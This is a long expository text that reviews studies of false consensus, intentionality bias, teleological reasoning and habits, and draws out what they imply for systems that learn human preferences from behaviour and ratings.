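Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students one of four short stories ending in a choice. In one, a man outside a supermarket asks the reader whether they like shopping there. The reader says yes, and the man asks them to sign a release so that the chain can use the secretly filmed conversation in a television commercial. In another, a driver gets a $20 speeding ticket that has the right speed but many other details wrong, and can either pay by post or contest it in court. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice.

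Students who would have signed the release thought that 76 per cent of their peers would sign, while those who would have refused thought that 57 per cent would. Students who would have paid the fine thought that 72 per cent of their peers would pay, while those who would have gone to court thought that 52 per cent would. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose one option estimated that 65.7 per cent of their peers would choose it, while those who did not choose it estimated 48.5 per cent.

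A hypothetical choice has no consequences, so the researchers also made a real request. They asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to keep a tally of people's comments. Anyone could refuse and still get course credit. The 48 who agreed estimated that 62 per cent of students would agree, and the 32 who refused estimated 33 per cent.

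Since 60 per cent of the students agreed to wear the sign, those who agreed had estimated the share almost correctly, while those who refused were wrong by 27 points. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes this as typical, with false consensus much more pronounced among people in the minority. The story about a term paper shows this more clearly. The fifth of students who preferred to write it in a group thought that 54 per cent of their peers felt the same. The four fifths who preferred to write alone thought that 67 per cent of their peers shared their preference, which was too low.

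Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students about their own tastes, habits and expectations. On 32 of 34 questions, students who belonged to a category thought it was more common than other students did, although only about half of the differences were statistically convincing. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52 per cent of students preferred it, while those who preferred white bread estimated 37 per cent. The effect was strongest for political predictions and too small to detect for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

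Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated two of the stories as part of a project that tested 28 psychological findings on people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the findings held up, and the median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, down from 0.60 in the original studies. Both false consensus effects held up and were larger than in the original study. Among the 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, those who would sign estimated that 69 per cent of others would too, and those who would refuse estimated 43 per cent, a difference of 1.18 standard deviations compared with 0.99 in the original. Among the 7,827 people who read the speeding ticket story, the estimates were 72 and 49 per cent, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations compared with 0.80.

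Part of the reason may be that people who choose differently picture the options differently. A student who imagines classmates jeering at the sandwich board will refuse to wear it and expect others to refuse, while one who mainly imagines disappointing the experimenter will agree and expect others to agree. Gilovich (1990), in *Differential construal and the false consensus effect*, found that the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation, and larger for a general version of a question than for a specific one. People who chose differently had also interpreted the options differently, and when he led people to interpret them in the same way, they tended to make the same choice. People may therefore misjudge what others will choose because they don't notice that others are picturing something different, rather than because they are wrong about others' tastes.

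### Why unlike choices look revealing

Ross and colleagues had a second finding that matters at least as much for inferring goals. After deciding whether to wear the sandwich board, each student rated eight character traits, including shyness and cooperativeness, in one person who had supposedly agreed and one who had refused. A rating of zero meant the student had no reason to think the person differed from the average, and 50 points in either direction meant the student was certain of a large difference. The researchers added up the distances from zero, so a higher total meant the student read more into the choice.

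Students who had refused gave the person who agreed a total of 140 and the person who refused only 107. Students who had agreed gave totals of 120 and 125. The refusers thought that wearing the sign revealed much more about someone than declining to, whereas those who had agreed saw little difference. In the four stories, both groups read more into the option they had rejected, although this was clear in only two.

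People who expect others to resemble them are also quick to see others as unusual. The two tendencies are consistent, because an observer who thinks a choice is rare should infer more from it about the person who makes it. In the equation that Walker and colleagues applied to essays and donations, an act changes the best estimate of the actor's disposition, *d*, roughly in proportion to the share of people who would have done otherwise. If *d* has a standard deviation of 1, as in the museum example, a student who expects 67 per cent to refuse should raise her estimate of a sign-wearer's *d* by about 0.57, while one who expects 38 per cent to refuse should raise it by only 0.32. Both students would be reasoning correctly from their own estimates of how common it is to wear the sign.

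The data mostly fit this explanation. When Ross and colleagues adjusted for the students' estimates of how common each choice was, they no longer detected an effect of a student's own choice on the character ratings for the sandwich board or for two of the stories. The effect remained for the other two stories, so the estimates may not fully explain it.

False consensus can produce correspondence bias. An observer who would refuse a request assumes that the situation puts little pressure on anyone to accept, so she attributes another person's acceptance to character. Ross and colleagues suggested that this may partly explain why people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by personality. Everyone else sometimes responds differently from the way the observer would, so they seem to her to have more distinctive traits than she does.

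Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system on the judgements of raters who would never work nights. A nurse volunteers for night shifts because they pay 50% more. The raters think hardly anyone would accept this offer, so they conclude that she must love working at night, and the system learns to keep her on nights even when the extra pay ends. Raters who would have accepted the offer would have inferred less about her preferences from her choice.

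### A sample of one

A gap between two groups' estimates shows that at least one group is wrong, but not that anyone reasoned badly. Robyn Dawes made this objection in 1989, and Krueger and Clement explain it using an urn of red and blue chips in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (1994).

Suppose that every possible mix of colours is equally likely. Before drawing a chip, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is one half. A person then draws one chip, and it is blue. This rules out an all-red urn and makes the mostly blue urns more probable, because they yield blue chips more often. If *p* is the share of blue chips in a large urn, the probability density of *p* changes from 1 to 2*p*, and its expected value becomes

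∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3

More generally, after *k* blue chips in *n* draws, the best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

Someone who knows nothing about a choice except what she would do herself is in the same position. She should expect two thirds of people to agree to wear the sign if she would agree herself, and one third if she would refuse. Two perfect reasoners can therefore differ by 33 percentage points. The actual gap was 29 points for the sandwich board, 17 on average for the four stories, and 26 and 24 in the two replications, so by this standard people projected slightly too little.

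But the standard assumes that the observer knows nothing about other people, and an observer who knows more should give less weight to her own choice. If her other knowledge is worth *m* observations, counting the flat prior as two, her own answer should move her estimate by 1/(m + 1). A gap of 25 points is right when *m* is 3, which is plausible for a request as strange as wearing a sandwich board. For bread, the 15-point gap is right only if *m* is less than 6, but students have presumably seen far more than six people eat.

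### Weighting one's own answer too heavily

Krueger and Clement accepted that some projection is rational and tested whether people project too much. They had 122 students at Brown University agree or disagree with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry" and "I have no fear of spiders", then estimate how many people would agree with each. They measured the errors in these estimates against national figures. If the students had used their own answers only as evidence, their errors should have been unrelated to those answers. Instead, they tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the others. The correlation between their answers and their errors averaged 0.16, which is small but reliably above zero.

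The researchers also tried to remove the bias. They warned some students about it and asked them to be as accurate as possible, and showed others the true figure after every estimate. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. With neither, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates about 13 points higher than those who disagreed. With both, the gap was 9 points, a reduction that could be due to chance.

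However, the students would have done worse if they had ignored their own answers. Their estimates correlated with the true figures at only 0.07, and at 0.01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers, which means nearly all of their slight accuracy came from projection. But students with unusual answers projected as much as students with typical ones, and so made the most biased estimates.

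A second experiment compared how much people's estimates depended on their own answer and on a stranger's. Ninety-seven students said whether they agreed that criticism or scolding hurt them terribly, and estimated how many people would agree. They then learned how one other person, supposedly drawn at random from a database, had answered, guessed that person's estimate, and gave their own estimate again. They expected the stranger to show about as much false consensus as they showed themselves. But the stranger's answer made a difference of only 9.5 points to their final estimates, while their own answer made a difference of 21.2 points.

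The clearest comparison is between students who agreed and met a stranger who disagreed, and students who disagreed and met a stranger who agreed. Counting themselves, both groups had seen one person agree and one disagree. The students who agreed estimated that 59 per cent of people would agree, while those who disagreed estimated 47 per cent.

In a third experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated what percentage of participants had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then 20, and gave a new estimate each time. After 20 such participants, a student's own choice should change the estimate by less than 5 points. But students who would have worn the sign estimated 67 per cent, and those who would have refused estimated 52. This 15-point gap was not reliably smaller than the initial 20-point gap.

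Another 97 students did the same task with chips from an urn. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue, when the right answer was two thirds. This weakens Dawes's defence, because if people don't see that a single chip is informative, an understanding of small-sample statistics is unlikely to be why they project their own choices. They may get close to the rational answer for some other reason, and then fail to revise it when they get better evidence.

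### Friends as a sample

Krueger and Clement's comparison assumes that the students differed only in their own answers. But someone who is hurt by criticism may also have sensitive friends. If so, the students who agreed and those who disagreed had seen different samples of people all their lives, and learning one more stranger's answer should not have brought their estimates together.

In *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) asked a representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people about their own income, health, work stress and similar matters, and had them estimate how the whole country would answer. Three months later, 1,416 of them described the friends, relatives and colleagues they met face to face. On average, these descriptions matched the country more closely than the direct estimates did. People seem to know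 their own circles well but make mistakes when they generalize from them.

In *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (2018), Galesic and colleagues describe a country in which 60 per cent of people vote red and the rest blue. People tend to know others like themselves, so 72 per cent of a red voter's friends vote red. The voter realizes that her friends are not typical and leaves out the tenth of them who are most like her. Of the rest, 69 per cent vote red. She also fails to recall one red voter in ten, which brings her estimate down to 62 per cent.

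The same steps apply to a blue voter with an equal tendency to know people like himself. In his circle, 42 per cent vote red. Leaving out the friends most like him raises this to 47 per cent, and forgetting a tenth of the red voters lowers it to 42. The two voters' estimates end up 20 points apart, about as far as the students' in the experiments, although neither voter gave special weight to their own vote.

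Imperfect recall can reverse the effect. In *False Consensus About False Consensus* (2013), Galesic and colleagues asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking and having gone without money for food. When people estimated only how common their own group was, they sometimes gave a lower figure than people outside the group did, apparently because they could not recall all of its members. When they had to estimate both groups, with percentages that added up to 100, false consensus usually returned. A designer who asks raters how many users want something may therefore get a different bias from one who asks how many do not.

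The social-circle account explains the results for voting and bread well, because people have seen what their friends do. It explains the sandwich-board result less well, since few students have friends who have faced that request. A guess about what one's friends would do should also carry little weight against the actual choices of 20 people. So people probably do give their own choices too much weight, but some of the weight that Krueger and Clement measured may reflect what the students believed about their friends.

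The account also suggests that raters who have to say what most people want might do better to describe the people they know, provided that together they know a wide enough range of people. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking how they themselves will vote.

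### A prior centred on the wrong person

Suppose that a service plans people's dinners, and that taste in spice runs from −1 (mild) to +1 (hot), with an average of 0. An observer who likes hot food assumes that a new user does too, and the service copies her judgement. In fact the user's preference is −1. If the observer's assumption counts as *m* observations, and *n* of the user's choices average −1, the estimate is

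estimate = (m · (+1) + n · (−1)) / (m + n)

After five dinners, an observer who gives her assumption the weight of 10 observations estimates the user's preference at +0.33, so she still thinks he likes his food hotter than most people do. If she gives her assumption the weight of two observations, her estimate is −0.43.

| Dinners observed | Estimate if the prior counts as 10 | Estimate if the prior counts as 2 |
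|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | +0.82 | +0.33 |
| 5 | +0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| 20 | −0.33 | −0.82 |
| 50 | −0.67 | −0.92 |
| 200 | −0.90 | −0.98 |

The prior has the wrong centre and too much weight. Suppose the right prior is centred at 0 and counts as two observations. The estimate after five dinners would then be −0.71. With the right centre but a weight of 10, it would be −0.33, and with the wrong centre but the right weight, it would be −0.43. Either fault alone makes the service underestimate the user's taste for mild food, but the estimate has the wrong sign only when both are present.

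Krueger and Clement's third experiment gives some idea of how confident people are in their priors. As the number of unanimous strangers rose from 3 to 20, students who would have refused the sign raised their estimates of how common the strangers' choice was from about 40 to 52 per cent. A Bayesian would revise an estimate so little only if the belief held after the third stranger carried as much weight as about 70 observations. The students with the urn also revised their estimates too little, so this underreaction is not specific to judgements about people.

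The bias faded much faster in Devaine and Daunizeau's *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* (2017). They had 56 people predict choices that involved waiting, physical effort or risk. Participants were told that an earlier participant had made these choices, but a computer program had made them. In some blocks the program gave these factors the same weight as the participant did, and in others a different weight. Over the first five of the 40 trials, participants predicted less accurately when the weights differed, but by the last five they did equally well in both kinds of block. They saw the correct answer after every prediction and earned money for accuracy, whereas Krueger and Clement's students only imagined meeting the strangers.

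A value learner that copies false consensus will therefore do the most harm where it has few observations of the person it is serving, as with new users and rare decisions. A service can observe 20 dinners in a month, but most people choose a pension or a care home only a few times in their lives. Observations of other choices help with a rare decision only if the learner can tell how they relate to it.

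The estimates are also worse for users with minority preferences. The error is *m*/(*m* + *n*) times the distance between the observer's preference and the user's. Suppose four users in five share the observer's taste for hot food and the fifth prefers it mild. After five dinners, with *m* at 10, the error is zero for the majority and 1.33 for the minority. The average is only 0.27, so a designer who looks at average error could miss the problem. Raters from the majority would miss it too, since the system's guesses match their own.

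Even people who work with public opinion may project their own views onto it. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe work from 2024 in which lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion reflected their own views. People seem to project less onto groups they don't belong to. In an earlier study, Krueger and a colleague found that participants projected too much onto people in general and onto their own sex, but not onto the opposite sex. Raters may therefore be most likely to project their own preferences onto users when they can't see how those users differ from them.

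The error can persist in two ways even as data accumulate. The first is through β, the estimate of how carefully a person chooses. Devaine and Daunizeau's model of the observer can respond to a surprising choice either by revising its estimate of the person's attitude or by raising its estimate of how randomly the person chooses. In their simulations, the further a person's attitude was from the centre of the prior, the more the model attributed the person's choices to randomness, so its estimate of the attitude levelled off short of the truth. Someone whose tastes differ greatly from the observer's may therefore seem erratic, and each further choice then does less to correct the observer's estimate of those tastes.

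The second is through the differences in interpretation that Gilovich found. A user may ask for "spicy" food and mean a little black pepper, but an observer who assumes the word means what she would mean by it will serve chillies. This mistake affects the likelihood, and repeating the request fifty times won't correct it, though sending the dish back might.

### When projection helps

Assuming that others share one's tastes can also be a good starting point for learning theirs. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, had 31 hungry participants learn which snacks another person had chosen. They first measured what each participant would pay for the snacks. The participants then saw each of 20 pairs of snacks 30 times and guessed which snack the other person had picked. After each guess, a box marked one snack as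 correct, but it marked the wrong one a fifth of the time.

Participants made more mistakes when the other person's taste differed from their own, especially at the beginning, and still did in the last ten rounds, after their performance had stopped improving. The researchers best explained this with a model that had two biases. Participants began with a prior that favoured their own preference, which feedback overcame. They also leaned towards the snack they liked with every choice, and this bias did not fade. A system trained to match their guesses would keep some of this second bias however much it learned about the other person.

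This bias toward one's own preferences may have little to do with beliefs about other people. Another 30 participants did the same task without knowing that the right answers were someone's choices, and they showed similar effects. People apparently find it easier to pick a snack they like, regardless of the question.

To test how these biases affect learning, Tarantola and colleagues simulated every participant learning the preferences of every other participant. A learner that started from its own tastes did up to 7.2 percentage points better on the first round than one with no initial opinion. That advantage disappeared as feedback accumulated. With both biases at their measured strength, the learner was ahead by 0.69 points over the whole task. The benefit was larger when the feedback was less reliable.

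Projection helped because the participants' tastes overlapped. On average, about 70 per cent preferred one snack in a pair and 30 per cent preferred the other. If every pair split that way, two people picked at random would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so one's own taste would predict another person's slightly better than a coin flip. When the researchers replaced the real preferences with random ones, projection made the learner worse than a neutral one, though the loss was smaller than the gain had been with real preferences.

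The participants who knew they were learning about a person also did better than the others before any feedback, because they took account of which snacks were popular. A value learner with records of many users can do this directly, by starting from what people choose instead of what a rater would choose. A new user with unusual tastes will still get a poor first guess, but the system can learn from the same records how much users differ, and so how quickly it should let his own choices override the average.

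## Promiscuous teleology: seeing purposes where there are none

With enough records, a value learner can correct a wrong guess about what someone wants, as long as the person had a goal. If she pressed a button by accident, every goal the learner considers is wrong. An observer prone to promiscuous teleology would still pick one. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen introduced the term for a tendency she found in young children.

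Writers often conflate three tendencies. People explain natural things by what they are good for, take accidents to be deliberate, and see agents in moving shapes. Someone who thinks that rain falls so that crops can grow need not believe that the rain wants anything. Someone who thinks a guest broke a vase on purpose, when it was an accident, is right that the guest has goals but wrong that she meant to break it. Someone who sees a triangle chase a circle attributes a goal to something that can't have one. A value learner mostly observes people, so mistaking accidents for choices would do the most harm in its everyday use. The other two tendencies matter when it must determine what can have preferences.

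### Why children think rocks are pointy

Kelemen (1999), in *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, showed 48 American schoolchildren and 16 undergraduates pictures of unfamiliar prehistoric animals and of things found near them, such as a pointy rock and a still pond. She asked why each thing was the way it was and offered two answers. For the rock, one answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The other was that the rock was pointy for a purpose, either to stop animals from sitting on it and smashing it or to let them scratch an itch.

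For nonliving things, the undergraduates chose the purpose 11 per cent of the time, and 11 of the 16 never chose it. Children of about seven chose it 71 per cent of the time, eight-year-olds 75 per cent, and ten-year-olds 57 per cent. The youngest preferred purposes that benefited the rock, whereas the ten-year-olds preferred purposes that benefited animals. Kelemen then repeated the study with new participants, first telling them how clouds form and asking them to think like scientists. Only the ten-year-olds shifted away from purposes.

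Guessing between two answers would produce 50 per cent, so the ten-year-olds' 57 per cent is weak evidence of a preference. One of the answers, that bits of stuff piled up, also doesn't explain very well why a rock is pointed. But Kelemen had found much the same in preschool children with a different question. She asked whether things such as a tiger are made for something, such as being seen at a zoo, or whether that is just something they can do. The children tended to say that things of all kinds were made for something.

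Kelemen (1999) also suggested that the tendency might come from children learning very early that people make and use objects for a purpose. On this account, when children have no other explanation for a mountain, they treat it a little like a tool that somebody made. Frank Keil had proposed a rival view, that even young children reserve purposes for artefacts and living things. In his study, seven- and eight-year-olds preferred to explain why a plant is green by a purpose and why an emerald is green by a physical cause. Kelemen objected that Keil's purpose-based explanations used phrases such as "it helps there be more of them", which suit plants better than stones whatever a child thinks about purposes.

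If children see purposes where there are none only because they lack other explanations, adults without scientific schooling should do the same. In *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, Casler and Kelemen (2008) studied Romani adults in Romania to separate the effects of age and schooling. They concluded that people do not simply grow out of the tendency.

### Adults in a hurry

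Educated adults may still have the tendency and suppress it. To test this, Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge explanations such as "the sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize", some at a fast pace, others at a moderate pace or with no time limit. Hurried students accepted more of the unwarranted explanations but made no more errors on control statements. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, found the same effect of time pressure in physicists, chemists, geologists and humanities professors. Rottman (2017) concludes that American adults have a deep-seated tendency to see purposes in nature.

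*Means to an end* (2025) found the effect again. People given nine false purpose statements accepted 5.9 of them on average when hurried and 4.5 when they had to wait. Even with time to think, they accepted half, far more than the 11 per cent Kelemen found for rocks. The two studies used different statements and different people, but they also set different tasks, since Kelemen's undergraduates could choose between the purpose and a physical explanation.

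Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, doubt that hurry exposes a hidden belief in purposes. In their two large online studies, hurried people accepted more explanations that were objectively false, which could explain the effect without any special attraction to purposes. The usual rules for excluding participants also left hurried and unhurried groups that differed in other ways. If belief in purposes were the default, accepting a purpose should take no effort and rejecting one should take some, but the studies did not find this pattern.

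The statements are also ambiguous. "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" might mean that someone designed trees for this, that trees evolved to do it, or only that animals benefit. A reader with three seconds to judge it may settle for the last meaning, which is true. Lombrozo and Carey (2006) examined what people commit themselves to when they accept such explanations. In their account, a purpose is a good explanation when the function helped to bring the thing about. We can therefore say that birds have wings so that they can fly, because flight helped winged ancestors to survive, but not that the sun shines so that plants can grow, because plants did nothing to bring about sunlight.

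Ojalehto, Waxman and Medin offered another reading in 2013, drawing partly on research with Indigenous communities in the Americas. Someone who says that rain falls so that plants can grow may be describing how rain and plants depend on each other, with no designer in mind. On this reading, marking the statement as a mistake about purpose misses what the speaker meant. A value learner trained on such statements could wrongly take "so that" to describe a goal.

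### On purpose or by accident

Rosset (2008) proposed in *It's no accident* that people automatically assume any action is intentional and need time and effort to conclude otherwise. The theory has the same two steps as Gilbert's account of correspondence bias.

In *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, Eisenkoeck (2019) gave people sentences such as "She broke the vase" and asked whether such things generally happen on purpose or by accident. Some had 2.4 seconds to answer and others had 5. Hurried participants answered "on purpose" for 22 per cent of the actions that are usually accidents, compared with 15 per cent for those with more time. For ambiguous actions that people usually intend, hurry made little difference (66 and 69 per cent). Even in a hurry, people judged nearly four in five of the likely accidents to be accidental.

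Rosset asked other participants to describe the actions in their own words, without mentioning accidents to them. They mostly described the actions as deliberate, even the breaking of the vase. This result may be more worrying for a value learner, because people who describe what others do are rarely offered "by accident" as an option.

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no effect of hurry on judgments of ambiguous actions, and their participants judged unintentional actions more quickly and consistently than intentional ones. Eisenkoeck points out that the sample was small and that an effect appeared when the two kinds of ambiguous action were pooled. Her replication, with 294 people, found the effect for likely accidents. But more of the hurried participants were excluded for missing too many sentences, which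 left 129 hurried participants and 165 with more time. Roberts and colleagues had the same worry about exclusions in studies of natural purposes.

A sentence's grammar may also favour one answer, since "she broke the vase" presents her as controlling the event. To avoid this, James Moore and a colleague showed viewers a video of a finger strapped to a key and told them that either the person pressed the key or a hidden pulley pulled it down. The pulley did it every time, but viewers called 64 per cent of the movements intentional. All of those judgements were wrong, though a viewer who assumes that people usually move their own fingers has some reason to favour that answer.

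Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, used the video to test whether judging a movement unintentional takes mental effort. Viewers had to remember no digits, one digit or six while they watched. In an online experiment with 323 people, they called 59, 61 and 63 per cent of the movements intentional, differences small enough to be due to chance. A laboratory experiment with 42 people found no effect either. Gilbert's observers, by contrast, stopped correcting for the situation when they were busy. The online memory task was fairly easy, though, since people with six digits to remember still answered about nine in ten memory questions correctly.

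The shape of the finger mattered much more. Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025), in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, filmed two people, one with a bent finger and one with a straight finger, and moved the button themselves with a hidden rod. The 41 viewers in the analysis called about two thirds of the bent finger's movements intentional, but only about a quarter of the straight finger's. For the straight finger, they were also faster to answer "unintentional" (0.59 seconds) than "intentional" (0.72 seconds). If everyone's first thought were that the person meant it, "intentional" should have been the faster answer. The viewers seem to have asked whether the hand looked like it was pressing a button, which is a reasonable question about the likelihood.

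How an action is described also affects whether people see it as intentional. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) found in five studies that people call simple movements intentional regardless of what they know about the actor's state of mind, but use that knowledge when they judge more abstract actions. A guest who knocks over a vase while reaching for the salt did mean to move her arm. If a learner correctly records that movement as intended, but then does the same for everything the movement caused, it will infer that she wanted to break the vase.

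### Triangles that chase circles

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle move around a box with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, who fought, hid and chased one another. The students attributed goals to the shapes without being told that they had any, unlike participants in Baker's maze experiment, whose instructions said that the dots had goals.

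Eisenkoeck describes an evolutionary explanation, due to Justin Barrett and others, that people detect agents too readily because overlooking a hidden predator is more dangerous than running from the wind. The students' interpretations were still reasonable. Suppose a circle can move in any of four directions, and a triangle follows it through ten moves. If the triangle moved at random, the chance of this would be about one in a million. Pursuit is a far better explanation than coincidence, and somebody had in fact planned the movements. But the students' descriptions mostly left out the film-makers, who were the only ones with goals. Describing a triangle as a bully is also very different from believing that it has feelings, and a machine that learns from such descriptions cannot easily distinguish the two.

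### The chairman who did not care

In 1997, Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people call an action intentional when the actor wants the outcome, believes the action will bring it about, decides to act, has the necessary skill and is aware of what she is doing. Knobe (2003) then found an exception, known as the side-effect effect, in which people sometimes call an effect intentional even though they know that nobody wanted it.

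Knobe told people in a New York park about a company chairman who is considering a new programme that will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit, and he goes ahead. Eighty-two per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe told other people the same story with "harm" changed to "help" and the chairman just as indifferent. Only 23 per cent said he helped the environment intentionally. Klein and colleagues, who replicated false consensus in their large project, also repeated this experiment and found an even larger difference.

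One explanation is that people want to blame the chairman and adjust their judgement of his intention to fit. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) defend the asymmetry instead. Most people follow norms, so we learn little about a person's motives when they do. Breaking a norm takes a motive strong enough to overcome it. Suppose the chairman had said nothing, and half of all chairmen care about the environment. Nine in ten of those who care would reject a harmful programme, and all the others would accept it. If he goes ahead, the probability that he doesn't care rises from 50 to 91 per cent. If the programme is helpful and every chairman would accept it, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

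This justifies concluding that the chairman puts profit above the environment, but not that he wants the harm. Guglielmo and Malle (2010), in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, found that people can make this distinction. Participants who could choose among several descriptions rarely said he harmed the environment intentionally, and preferred to say he did so knowingly. A designer who asks raters only whether an outcome was intentional, then stores every "yes" as a preference, will produce a machine that infers people want to do harm much more often than they want to do good.

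### What people know about habits

People often repeat an action because it was rewarded before, even though it serves no current goal. Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. An observer who assumed that these rats were planning would have inferred that they still wanted the food.

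Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people allow for this in others. They showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Among those who had seen two trips, 94 per cent predicted that he would take it, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen eight. In research on virtual mazes, by comparison, most people overlooked about half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

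When the instructions said that the commuter might have formed a habit, people thought he was more likely to keep to his old route the longer he had used it, with the probability reaching about one half after 100 days. When the instructions didn't mention habits, people's predictions hardly changed with the number of days.

People did better in a scenario about a door knob. A man starting a new job learns that the knob on his office door jams if he turns it anticlockwise. If the knobs in his home turned clockwise, participants were fairly confident that he would turn this one the right way (83 on a scale where 100 meant definitely clockwise). If his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the rating fell to 41. They expected him to follow his habit especially when he was in a rush, and thought he was more likely to get it right if he hesitated first.

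The researchers then told 41 people that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague inside for a day, and asked why. When the mistake matched how his knobs at home worked, 32 chose habit, eight chose accident and one thought he had wanted to trap the colleague. When it did not match, 27 chose accident, nine chose habit and five thought he had done it on purpose. So most people do have "no goal" in their hypothesis space, and they use it readily when a question lists it or the story brings it to mind. They use it less readily when they have to think of it themselves, and Rosset's participants did not readily think of it either.

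### The broken vase

Suppose a guest's arm sweeps across a table and knocks a vase to the floor. Someone who wanted to break it would have moved like this with probability 0.9. An accident would look like this with probability only 0.05, because most accidents look clumsier. If 2 per cent of such breakages are intended, the probability that she meant it is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

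An observer who thinks intended and accidental breakages are equally common will be about 95 per cent sure that she meant it, while one who does not consider accidents will be certain.

The guest then gasps and offers to pay. Suppose each reaction is eight times as likely after an accident as after a deliberate act, and the two reactions are independent. The three observers' estimates of the probability that she meant it change as follows:

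| Observer's starting view | After the vase falls | After the gasp | After the offer to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of breakages are intended | 27% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Half are intended | 95% | 69% | 22% |
| All are intended | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An observer with a bad prior needs only a little more evidence to correct it, but one who never considers an accident has to explain the guest's gasp by adding another goal, such as wanting to seem innocent, and so concludes that the guest is both destructive and dishonest.

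Where people fall between these observers depends on how they encounter the event. Rosset's hurried participants and those who judged the man with the door knob look like observers with a somewhat inflated prior. Her participants who described events in their own words were closer to the observer in the last row.

Machines that infer goals by inverse planning have a similar problem. The noisy-choice formula allows for mistakes, but it makes serious ones extremely rare. Let β be 1, and suppose that a man values keeping a vase 10 units above breaking it. Under the formula, he breaks it about once in every 22,000 times he passes. If he doesn't care either way, he breaks it half the time, because the formula treats every pass as a choice between two options. So after seeing him break it once, a learner that was 99.9 per cent sure he valued the vase that highly will be 92 per cent sure that he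 didn't care about it.

The chance of knocking something over by accident doesn't depend so strongly on its value. People are more careful around expensive things, but they do break them. If the learner's likelihood includes one extra term, which allows that one pass in a thousand ends in an accident whatever the man wants, the learner stays 68 per cent sure that he treasured the vase. A machine that copied people's judgements about accidents might well do better here than one that relied on the standard formula, since most people know that a man can break something he loves.

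### What a value learner would record as wanted

Slips distort estimates of rare wants the most. Suppose a phone user means to press one button 1,000 times a year and the button beside it five times, but one in a hundred presses meant for the first lands on the second. The second button then receives 15 presses, of which 10 are slips. A learner that counts every press as a choice would estimate that she wants the second button three times as often as she does. The same slips lower the first button's count by only 1 per cent.

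A reflex can contain information about what is good or bad for someone, even though it is not a choice. When a cook drops a hot pan, it is right to infer that she didn't want to burn her hand, but wrong to infer that she wanted soup on the floor. Attention is harder to interpret. Most people look towards a loud bang or a car crash, and a system that measures interest by where people look, or how long they pause over a video, will infer that they enjoy crashes.

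Habits are stable, and stability is one of the usual tests for a preference. Suppose that Gershman's commuter ignores a shortcut that would save him ten minutes and takes the old road four days in five. A learner that assumes noisy planning, with β at 1 per minute, has to infer that something about the old road is worth more than 11 minutes to him. It might attribute this to the view, and send him on a longer, scenic route when he visits another city. Showing him the shortcut once and seeing whether he keeps using it would give better evidence than observing more commutes, since habits change when people experience a better result.

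*Side effects* are difficult for a different reason. Every time a woman runs her old dishwasher, she gets clean plates and a noise that annoys the neighbours. Her behaviour alone can't show which of the two she wants. A learner that gives both equal credit will infer that she likes the noise as much as the plates. It can offer her a quiet machine and see whether she prefers it, or it can start by assuming that few people want noise for its own sake.

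*Chance regularities* become a problem when a learner tests many possible tastes at once. Suppose a man lets his music player choose songs at random. A service checks 100 properties of the songs he has heard, such as tempo, language and whether the singer is a woman, using a threshold that chance alone crosses one time in twenty. It will find about five preferences on average. If it then chooses songs to match, he will hear more songs with those properties, and the service may count this as confirmation.

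None of these cases shows that a person's behaviour is uninformative. In each, the learner needs to compare the proposed goal with an explanation of how the action could have come about without it. Raising the probability of "no goal" in every case would be a poor substitute for this comparison, because it would also dismiss unusual but real choices.

### Markets, forests and thermostats

An observer who considers only hypotheses that include a goal will find goals in anything that moves. She can assign a reward of 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to everything else, which makes the system a perfect planner by definition. Water running downhill fits the inverse-planning formula very well, with low altitude as its reward and a high β. A good fit alone therefore can't show that something has goals.

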